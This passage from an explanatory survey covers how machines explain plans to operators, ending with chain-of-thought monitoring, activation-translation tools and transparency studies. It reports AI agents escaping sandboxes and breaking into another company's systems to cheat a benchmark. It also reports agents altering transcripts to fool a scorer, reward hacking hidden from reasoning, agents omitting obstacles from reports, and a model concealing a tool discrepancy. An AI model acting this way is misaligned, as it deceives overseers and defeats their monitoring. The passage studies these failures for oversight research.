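In their demonstration, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. The commander expects the robot to take a route that rubble has blocked. The robot's best route uses two passages that opened when walls collapsed, and explaining it requires three corrections to the map: one for each new passage and one for the blocked route. The robot could instead clear some rubble and use a corridor already on the map, which takes more work but is closest to what the commander expects. Even this plan requires one correction, that the expected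 route is blocked.

Chakraborti and colleagues later used similar maps in an experiment with 27 people. The average plans show how much the robot pays for each correction it avoids:

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the operator expects | None | 16 |

The compromise needs 1.5 fewer corrections than the robot's best plan but adds 3 units of cost, or 2 units per correction avoided. The expected plan needs one fewer correction than the compromise but adds another 7.5 units. With these averages, the formula would have a robot follow its best plan if α were above 0.5, follow the expected plan if α were below about 0.13, and compromise in between. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of plans.

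The formula includes the robot's costs but not the operator's effort in understanding a correction or checking a plan, as Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out the value of what an explanation teaches. A robot that acts as expected leaves the operator's false beliefs in place, and they may cause a conflict later when the robot has to do something unexpected. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest one use that avoids part of this problem. After a software update, a robot could keep behaving mostly as before and reveal its new abilities a few at a time.

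### How people wrote and judged explanations

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on people using maps of a damaged building.

In the first study, 22 participants played the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw the true map, the planned route and a teammate's faulty map, and marked corrections on the faulty map. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that each route was correct and the best available. They mostly listed every difference between the maps, perhaps because there were fairly few differences and no time limit. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal.

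People can therefore find minimal explanations by hand, at least on a small map. The study is weaker evidence that people prefer such explanations, since participants mostly gave them only when told to be brief. Some participants also went beyond correcting the map and compared the cost of the chosen route with that of particular alternatives. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that an explanation can also leave out what the teammate can infer from watching the robot. If the teammate has already seen it pass through a supposedly blocked corridor, they can work out that the corridor was clear.

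In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. Each saw 12 routes on a map that might be out of date and judged whether each route was the best available or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Participants could skip the map or ask for an explanation for a 5-point deduction. Depending on the map, the explanation gave all the differences, the minimal set, or only the differences that concerned actions in the plan.

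Most participants who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

But the task couldn't show whether the explanations helped people reject a bad plan. Whenever participants received a full or minimal explanation of the robot's best route, "the best available" was the right answer, so anyone who simply trusted the robot would have been correct. Participants had been warned that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but the study included no such routes, so it never tested their growing trust.

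Participants asked for explanations considerably less often when the plan was explicable, meaning that the route was already the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for mistakes and the difficulty of finding the best route unaided. The finding matters because the theory assumes that an operator with the right model will recognise an optimal plan. The numbers behind the comparison are unclear, since the paper lists 447 cases but 27 people judging 12 routes each would have produced only 324.

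The people who wrote explanations were students recruited through an email to the student body. Those who judged plans were between 19 and 31, apart from one who gave no details. None of them was responsible for a real robot. The researchers also supplied the faulty maps, so the program had the exact contents of the operator's model, which are the hardest thing to find out in practice.

### When the operator's model is unknown

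A robot that misjudges what the operator believes may correct the wrong belief. One way to reduce this risk is to choose an explanation that works for every model the operator might plausibly have.

Suppose Fetch doesn't know whether its operator has heard that moving requires crouching. The minimal explanation, that moving requires a tucked arm, works only if they haven't. Adding that tucking also causes Fetch to crouch makes the explanation work in both cases. As before, a lasting explanation is useful because it works whatever else the operator knows, as long as that knowledge is true.

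Each uncertain point doubles the number of possible models. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot is unsure about four points in its commander's model, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. The program only has to check two versions. In the most difficult, every doubtful obstacle is real and every doubtful advantage is missing. In the easiest, the reverse is true. If the robot's plan works in the most difficult version, it works in all 16, and if the easiest version has no better plan, none of the others does. The program searches for corrections that make the plan pass both tests, and in this example three are enough.

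One of the three corrections repeated something the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundant corrections can annoy people and reduce their trust. The robot can avoid this by asking a question first. For example, Fetch could ask whether the operator knows that moving requires crouching, and then give one correction instead of two. If the operator doesn't know, Fetch needs to say only that moving requires a tucked arm, and if the operator does, it needs to say only that tucking its arm also makes it crouch.

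If the robot can estimate how likely each possible model is, it can also settle for an explanation that will probably work. If there is a 90% chance that the operator hasn't heard about crouching, the minimal explanation has a 90% chance of success, and the designer can decide whether that is good enough. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) develops this approach for models written in formal logic and represents the robot's uncertainty about the human as a probability distribution.

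An operator's question is evidence of what they believe. Someone who asks "Why didn't you just drive there with the block?" presumably thinks that would have worked. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a method that starts from such a question and assumes that the operator's model is the machine's model with some details missing. The program looks for the fewest details it could add to show that the suggested plan is impossible. For the Fetch robot, it could add everything about the arm's position, and the operator would see that the robot can't move until it has tucked its arm.

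An operator may have false beliefs, such as that a clear corridor is blocked, so it is often too generous to assume that they only lack details. The same method can still show why their suggested plan fails, but they may still think the robot's plan is impossible, and would then have to ask about each step they doubt.

Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, start with no knowledge of the human's model and let the robot learn about it through dialogue. In their example, block a is on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot plans four steps: lift a off b, put a on the table, pick up b, and stack b on a. The exchange then runs as follows:

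1. The human proposes a single step, stacking b on a.
2. The robot replies that it has to be holding b before it can stack it.
3. The human proposes two steps, picking up b and stacking it.
4. The robot replies that it can't pick up b while something is on top of it.
5. The human agrees with the robot's plan.

Each plan the human proposes shows the robot another gap in the human's model. The human can also reply that a correction is redundant, or explain why they think a step in the robot's plan is impossible.

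The dialogue ends when the two agree on the plan, which can happen before their models match. In this example, the human still doesn't know that a block must be on top of another before the robot can lift it off. The error makes no difference here, but it produces an impossible plan in a later problem with three blocks. Ho and Tran also assume that both sides are truthful, use the same terms and understand each other perfectly. Their implementation uses a program in place of the human, so it doesn't show whether real operators could answer so precisely.

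### When the machine is wrong

All of these methods move the operator's model towards the machine's, which helps only if the machine's model is right. With MCAS, model reconciliation would have changed the crews' beliefs to match the faulty sensor's reading, and the explanation would still have been complete by the formal definition.

Zakershahrak and colleagues note that explaining a plan may lead the human to report that the robot's model is wrong. This helps during operation only if the robot can accept the correction.

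*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-way version in which neither side starts with the correct model. The human can start the exchange by interrupting, and the robot can start it when the human does something it didn't predict. A language model then identifies the missing fact and which side lacks it. If the human needs the correction, the robot asks them to repeat it in their own words, which checks their understanding better than an "I see". The exchange is complete when each side can predict the other's behaviour closely enough.

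Good predictions don't guarantee that either side is right, since two agents can share a false belief. Moorman and colleagues therefore plan to measure accuracy separately, by comparing both models with the facts. Their paper describes an experiment about hosting a dinner party but reports no results yet. The experiment would give both sides correct but incomplete information, so it would not test what happens when one of them is sure of something false.

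A robot at the German Aerospace Center puts two-way correction into practice. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, describe a wheelchair with a robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a mug. If it doesn't offer an action that the user expects, the user can ask why. Besch and colleagues distinguish five kinds of divergence between what the user thinks and what the robot's models contain:

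| What the user thinks | Example | Can the user correct the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows this kind of object, but it doesn't | A toy pineapple | Usually not |
| The robot has detected this object in the room, but it hasn't | A purple mug | Yes |
| The robot can perform this kind of action, but it can't | Cutting an apple | Usually not |
| The robot can perform the action now, but a condition is missing | Pouring from a thermos that the robot hasn't registered as grasped | Yes |
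| There is a problem, but there isn't one | Grasping an apple that the robot is ready to grasp | No correction needed |

A language model picks out the object and the action in the user's question and looks for them in the robot's own records, so the robot doesn't need a model of the user's beliefs. The search has four steps: checking whether the robot knows the object, whether the action is already available, whether the object is in the robot's record of the room, and whether a missing condition is blocking the action. If the language model finds no such condition, it tells the user that the robot has not learned the action. It also matches everyday words to the robot's labels, so a user can ask about a "greenish cup" that the robot has stored as a green mug.

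If the user disagrees with the answer, they can say so. If the robot has failed to detect a mug, for example, a second model that can interpret images looks for it in the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the robot adds the mug to its records anyway, and the user steers the arm towards it to show where it is. If the dispute is about a condition, the user can say "But the microwave is open!" and the robot changes its record. Adding new kinds of objects and actions usually requires an expert.

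Besch and colleagues tested explanation and correction on 40 recorded situations, running each one three times:

| Task | Situations | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether an object is in the robot's record of the room | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition is missing | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to find an undetected object | 16 | 78.1% |

Many of the errors about conditions came from obscure labels. The robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. When Besch and colleagues added a dictionary of such terms, accuracy rose to 92.4%. The same model did considerably worse on all three tasks when it had only the camera image and general information about the robot. This suggests that the good explanations came from the robot's records rather than plausible guesses.

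The test was small, and the marking was not fully independent. The percentages average the marks given by one author and by the language model that had produced the answers, though the two sets of marks agreed closely. Besch and colleagues used a small model from 2025, so a larger current one might do better, especially at suggesting where to move the wheelchair. They also tried the system on the real robot, but the experimenters gave the commands. No study has yet shown whether the intended users find the explanations helpful or notice when the robot is wrong.

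The design also relies heavily on the user being right. If the user insists that the microwave is open, the robot accepts this without checking, so a mistaken user could send the arm into a closed door. The risk may be acceptable in a kitchen, where the user can usually see the microwave better than the robot can, but it would be much greater in a cockpit. In the earlier knowledge conflict about altitude, neither the pilot nor the autopilot should just overwrite the other's figure. Resolving that conflict requires further evidence, and a rule for who controls the aircraft in the meantime.

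## Explaining learned systems and language-model agents

A BDI agent stores its goals and plans in a form that another program can read, and the Fetch robot plans from a written list of actions. A trained neural network has no such readable goals, plans or list of actions. Engineers produce it by adjusting up to billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they can inspect every number without learning which ones represent a goal or a mode. To explain what the network did, someone must first infer a model of it, and that model may be wrong.

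Model reconciliation corrects the operator's beliefs to match the model that the machine plans with. If the explainer only has a guess at how the machine works, the correction may replace one false belief with another. Researchers can test the guess by checking whether it predicts what the machine does in new situations, or by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The second test is stronger, because something can predict an action without causing it.

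### Conflicts with coding and office agents

An operator may give a coding agent one sentence of instructions and hear nothing until the job is finished. Meanwhile, the agent reads files, runs commands and makes choices that the instructions did not cover. In a Petri net like those of Pizziol and colleagues, the operator's token would move only when the agent reported something and the operator took it in.

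The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make a choice its operator would not have expected. If each step independently has a 1 in 200 chance of involving such a choice, a run of 20 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 200 steps has about a 63% chance.

Some of these choices are responses to obstacles. If a data file is missing, an agent might write a substitute so that the program runs. The operator and the agent share the goal of a working program, but only the agent has the information that the data are invented, so this is a knowledge conflict. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's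 coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

Other conflicts start with a false belief about what the agent is allowed to do. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a research workshop, gives the example of .gitignore, a file that lists which files a version-control program should leave out of its records. Programmers often list files containing passwords there. A user who thinks that a coding agent can't read the listed files may unintentionally send those passwords to an outside company.

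It is still hard to find out how common such beliefs are. Sanchez and colleagues point to recent work on what users know about an agentic chatbot (Brachman and colleagues, 2025) and on how people describe long tasks to an AI compared with a human colleague (Petridis and colleagues, 2026). But researchers use interviews, drawings, prediction tests and other methods, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

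The best-documented incident so far happened in July 2026, when agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of agents took part, looking for a way to get away with cheating on the evaluation. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

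This was closer to a logical conflict than a knowledge conflict. OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do, and the agents were working towards a good score by other means. An early explanation would therefore have been useful mainly as a reason to stop them.

### A simpler model fitted to behaviour

One way to explain a learned system is to treat it as a closed box. A researcher records many situations and what the system did in each, then fits something a person can read, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of recorded situations in which the simple model *g* chooses the same action as the learned system *f*:

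*fidelity = (number of situations where g(s) = f(s)) / (number of situations)*

An explanation can have a high fidelity score and still fail in the cases that matter most to an operator. For example, suppose a delivery robot keeps driving in 980 of 1,000 recorded situations and stops in the other 20. The rule "it always keeps driving" has a fidelity of 98%, but it is wrong every time the robot stops, which is when the operator will want an explanation.

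More than one rule may fit the same record. A fitted model can then fail on a new case, as a pilot's expectations did when Rushby's autopilot climbed without limit. An analyst can check a conventional autopilot's rule against its specification, but a neural network has no specification of that kind.

Experiments can narrow down which rules might explain a system's behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a small test from earlier work on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. In one version, the background instructions contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The model always gave an odd number without the formula. When the formula was included, the model almost always gave an even number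 and never mentioned the reward.

A simple rule, that the model gives whatever the formula rewards, predicts both results. Because the researchers added the formula themselves, the test also shows that the formula caused the change, but not how. The model might have treated the formula as a hidden instruction from its developer, or it might have been pursuing reward for its own sake. An operator would want to know which before trusting the model with other work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found the behaviour brittle, so even the simple rule may fail when someone rewords the prompt.

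### A rationale written by a second system

Rules are awkward to read in the middle of a task, so researchers have also tried to generate explanations in ordinary sentences. Around 2019, Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues did this for a program that played the arcade game Frogger. They recorded people explaining their own moves aloud, then trained a neural network to turn a game position and a move into a sentence a player might have said. People rated the sentences on qualities such as how well they seemed to justify the move.

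That work is now mostly of historical interest, since a current language model can write a fluent rationale from a log without special training. The basic weakness remains, because the system writing the rationale learns what a good reason sounds like and may have no access to what produced the action. If the Frogger program moved left because of a quirk in its training, the rationale would still describe a frog avoiding a car.

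A second system is more reliable when its explanations must come from records, as they did on Besch and colleagues' wheelchair. But the language model there could explain a missing condition only because the robot had stored its conditions explicitly. A learned system's log records what happened but usually not why, so a second system can report the events with some authority but can only guess at the reasons.

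### Reporting the state of unfinished work

Even a report of events can be hard to get right. When an operator takes over a half-finished task from an agent, the log and the agent's own summary may disagree. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) examines how to combine two such accounts. In the experiment, the outgoing worker was a person, and a language model wrote the report for the next worker.

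Bishop and colleagues considered model reconciliation and decided against it. A worker often has to write a handover report before anyone knows who will read it, so no program can calculate the smallest correction to the reader's beliefs. They instead reconciled the two accounts of the task with each other, which lets a researcher check every statement against the facts.

Thirteen students played a game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five hospital patients. They had ten minutes, interrupted halfway through by a memory puzzle, and could not finish everything. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. The software logged each player's movements, pickups and deliveries. By design, the log omitted the dialogue, which contained the patients' requests, so neither the log nor the player's report was complete.

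The program combined them in four steps:

1. It turned both accounts into short facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1", and kept a note of where each fact came from.
2. It matched the facts and marked each one as confirmed by both accounts, found in only one, or disputed.
3. It removed facts that later events had made out of date, such as a need for medicine that the patient had since received.
4. A language model wrote a report from what was left.

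Bishop and colleagues scored each report by the searching it would save a successor. If there are five rooms to search and the report narrows the patient's location to two, for example, it earns 1 − 2/5, or 60%, of the credit for that location. They also added up the effort that false statements would waste. Their overall measure counts wasted effort three times, on the reasoning that a successor who goes to the wrong room must then start the search again:

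*combined cost = (greatest possible saving − actual saving) + 3 × cost of false statements*

These are the median costs with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old language model:

| Report | Cost of false statements | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own report | 136 | 1,151 |
| Written from the log only | 0 | 275 |
| Written from both accounts, using the four steps | 46 | 370 |
| Written from both accounts, using a single prompt | 180 | 773 |

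The four-step report saved a median of 549 units of searching, more than the players' own reports (159) or the report from the log alone. The single prompt's report saved about as much as the four-step report, but its false statements added four times as much searching. It repeated the players' mistakes and included details that were in neither account.

Bishop and colleagues conclude that using both accounts preserves more useful information than using either alone. However, the report written only from the log scored best on their combined measure. Players misremembered names and places, and the program could not check anything the log did not cover. The ranking of the two reports depends on the factor of three, which Bishop and colleagues chose by hand and did not use in their statistical tests.

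The advantage of the four steps also depends on the language model. When Bishop and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model, the median combined cost was 233 with the four steps and 203 with a single prompt. The four steps may still be useful for audits, since they record every disagreement between the accounts, but this experiment no longer supports using them to make a strong model more accurate.

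Nobody took over the game from any of these reports, so the savings are estimates. The scoring also left out most of the players' advice, such as how to approach the task, which made up 35% of the clauses in their reports on average. An agent's summary might include similar advice, such as which approaches the agent had already tried without success. Apart from such advice, the summary would probably add less than the players' reports did, because a software agent's log normally includes the messages it received.

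### The agent's own written reasoning

An operator can turn to the agent itself to learn why it acted as well as what happened. Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The network that produces this text also uses it as input for the next step, so the text can help cause the action, unlike a rationale that another system writes afterwards. But the network can also work something out without writing it down, so the text may be incomplete even if every statement in it is true.

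Training can make a model's written reasoning less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

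During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start the figures work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
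|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the problem grew. In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

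Developers can avoid that mistake, but written reasoning may still become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator reading such a model's reasoning could see a sensible plan that omits the most important step.

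An agent may also change the record. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who examined the Hugging Face break-in, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and a message board the agents had used. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. These were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

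Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI says that monitoring it would have exposed the July agents in time. A written plan to break a rule is good evidence of trouble, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Translating internal activity into text

An important step that is missing from the reasoning may still be visible inside the network. As a language model processes each word or part of a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained a natural language autoencoder to translate activations into text.

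The tool consists of two more language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is *ĥ*, the error is:

*‖h − ĥ‖²*

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this error small, so no one has to know beforehand what the activation means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

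One of their cases resembles an automation surprise. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool for running code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The answer was right, but the user would have wrongly believed it came from the tool.

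The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had then relied on its own figure. References to deception appeared only when the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They then used a separate method, which traces the internal features that contribute to an output, and found that both figures influenced the answer, the model's own more strongly.

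In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. The translations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, so the researchers looked for faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. An operator who saw only the Russian reply would have been very unlikely to guess that cause.

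The researchers also tested a translation by editing it. As the model was completing a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, but when it did, it passed the stronger of the two tests for an inferred model.

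A more practical test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated investigator with the translation tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an investigator with other tools. The translation tool helped, but the investigator still failed in most attempts.

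### How a translation can mislead

The translations often contain false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four tools Anthropic had released for openly available models. They split each translation into claims and had a language model compare them with the text the original model was reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in that text or contradicted it. In one test of a tool they had trained themselves, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the translation gave three other names.

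The same descriptions still contained a lot of information. Given only a description from one of the four released tools, a language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Both results are possible because a description can identify something without being true of it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards identification. A note asking for the red house will still get a parcel to the only pink house on a street of white ones. Likewise, a successful reconstruction does not show that every claim in the description is correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by reversing individual claims in one released tool's descriptions, which could pass the reconstruction test on their general gist.

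Lek and colleagues also show that the training can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. With no description, the reconstructor might guess "right". The squared error is then 0 if the arrow points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, so the average is 2. If the verbalizer correctly describes the arrow as horizontal, that rules out half the possibilities. But a guess of "right" now has an error of 0 or 4, so the average is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for its description. They designed a training method that does reward such information, and in their tests it slowed the growth of false claims.

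The two groups disagree about how training affects accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Both groups checked claims about the text because nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning as directly. A claim that the text does not support may still correctly describe the model's internal state, as the references to Russian did.

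A tool may also produce a convincing description by restating the text the model is reading, without drawing on the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test for this. Researchers train several copies of a model to hint at different secret words without ever saying them, then give all the copies the same message. Since the message is identical, a tool that recovers each copy's secret word must be getting it from something other than the text.

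Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the translations for general themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several points, and confirming anything important by another method. An engineer investigating last week's failure has time to do this, but these steps take too long for an operator whose agent is about to delete a folder.

The computation required is another obstacle during operation, because the tool writes hundreds of words or parts of words for each activation it translates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sampled 50 points from each transcript in one study of real sessions. They looked for signs that the model internally represented its situation as a test, and found them in 2 of 50 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both sessions were about designing tests. Anthropic reports such signs in 26% of cases on a standard set of programming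 problems. If a model behaves differently when it represents a task as a test, rules fitted to its test results may not describe what it does in real use.

Simpler detectors need little enough computation to run all the time. Goodfire trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise reward hacking as it happens. Lindsey writes that tools for reading internal activity are also becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. A probe can still interrupt an agent before it acts, and the operator can then use the log and the agent's reasoning to find out what it was about to do.

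## Testing whether an explanation helps the operator

Interrupting an agent and showing the operator its reasoning is useful only if the operator then makes a better decision. Many experiments measure something easier, such as what people thought of the explanation. The measures below run from weak evidence to strong:

| Measure | How researchers collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity or usefulness | A fluent but false explanation can score well |
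| Trusting the machine | Questionnaires, or how often people accept its advice | Trust helps only when the machine is right |
| Predicting its next action | Asking what it will do, then comparing | An operator can predict a mistake without seeing that it is one |
| Noticing when it is wrong | Including wrong cases and counting how many people catch | People may notice and still not know what to do |
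| Resolving a conflict in time | Counting correct recoveries before a deadline | It is expensive to stage, so samples are small |

Operators can notice a problem without being able to resolve it. In Pizziol and colleagues' simulator, eight of nine pilots noticed the autopilot levelling off when it should have descended, but only one solved the problem. Other studies did not test whether participants could resolve a conflict. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2018 study included no impossible plans for participants to reject, and Winikoff's 2026 survey gave respondents no controls to operate.

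### Why trust can rise while error detection falls

Suppose a machine gives the right advice in 90 cases out of 100, and an explanation makes operators readier to accept it. These figures are invented:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 86 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 89 |
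| Machine errors missed | 4 | 7 |

The operators make more correct decisions overall, and their trust would probably grow because the advice is usually right. But they also miss nearly twice as many of the machine's errors. To show this, an experiment must include cases where the machine is wrong and report the results for those cases separately from overall accuracy.

An explanation may make people more willing to accept advice even if they don't study the reasons it gives. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It also cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

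*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how people respond to flawed reasoning from a language model. Higher trust and agreement correlated with lower detection of the flaws. Trust may have made people miss flaws, or missing flaws may have left their trust intact. People found missing steps harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts, so operators may also have trouble noticing when an agent leaves obstacles out of its reports.

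In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a better display for checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. For four tasks they used the standard log and screenshots. For the other four they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each with a tick, a question mark or a cross, and a list of the agent's assumptions, all linked to the evidence.

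| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because they rejected two fewer right answers. The new display also made checking faster, but people who missed an error were more confident when using it. The green ticks may have contributed, because they came from the agent's own reasoning and appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

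The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Participants could also do the task themselves in a browser, and several said they would not take that much trouble in everyday life.

One remedy for overreliance on a machine's advice is to make people decide before they see it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't reduce it. A company that chose between these designs by user ratings would therefore pick the less safe one.

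### Showing the machine's plans, reasons and uncertainty

Researchers who study pilots and other operators usually call this transparency. At a 2019 National Academies panel, Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory described a widely used model with three levels. At the first level, the machine shows its current state, goals and plans. The second adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. The third adds what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. For example, an autopilot could show that it is levelling off (level 1) because the speed is too high (level 2), and that it expects to resume the descent in about 20 seconds (level 3).

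*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) reports that in experiments on three military tasks, this information helped people use a machine's advice more appropriately, while trust stayed the same or rose. But each trial presented a separate, fixed situation, whereas in a real conflict the operator's first response changes what happens next.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), the main systematic review, covers 17 experiments on safety-critical work, selected from 1,714 search results. The overall trend favoured transparency, particularly when people had to respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it and step in. Nine experiments measured situation awareness, meaning how well people perceive what is happening, understand it and foresee what comes next. These found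 either an improvement or no effect. Only two of the 17 reported higher workload.

The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Twelve of the experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. One set of experiments with licensed nuclear operators also gave mixed results. Displays that showed what the automation was doing to individual components helped the operators respond faster to problems. When a more independent system ran the whole plant, dedicated displays of its activities did not clearly help, and operators detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks.

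Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe two earlier reviews of five experiments each. One found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and the other called the evidence for the main models incomplete or inconclusive. Later work is more favourable to transparency on average, but *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit, or found that people made less accurate decisions because they tended to agree with the advice.

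*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) shows that a benefit and a bias can occur together. In the experiment, 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the missions, a fuller display showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

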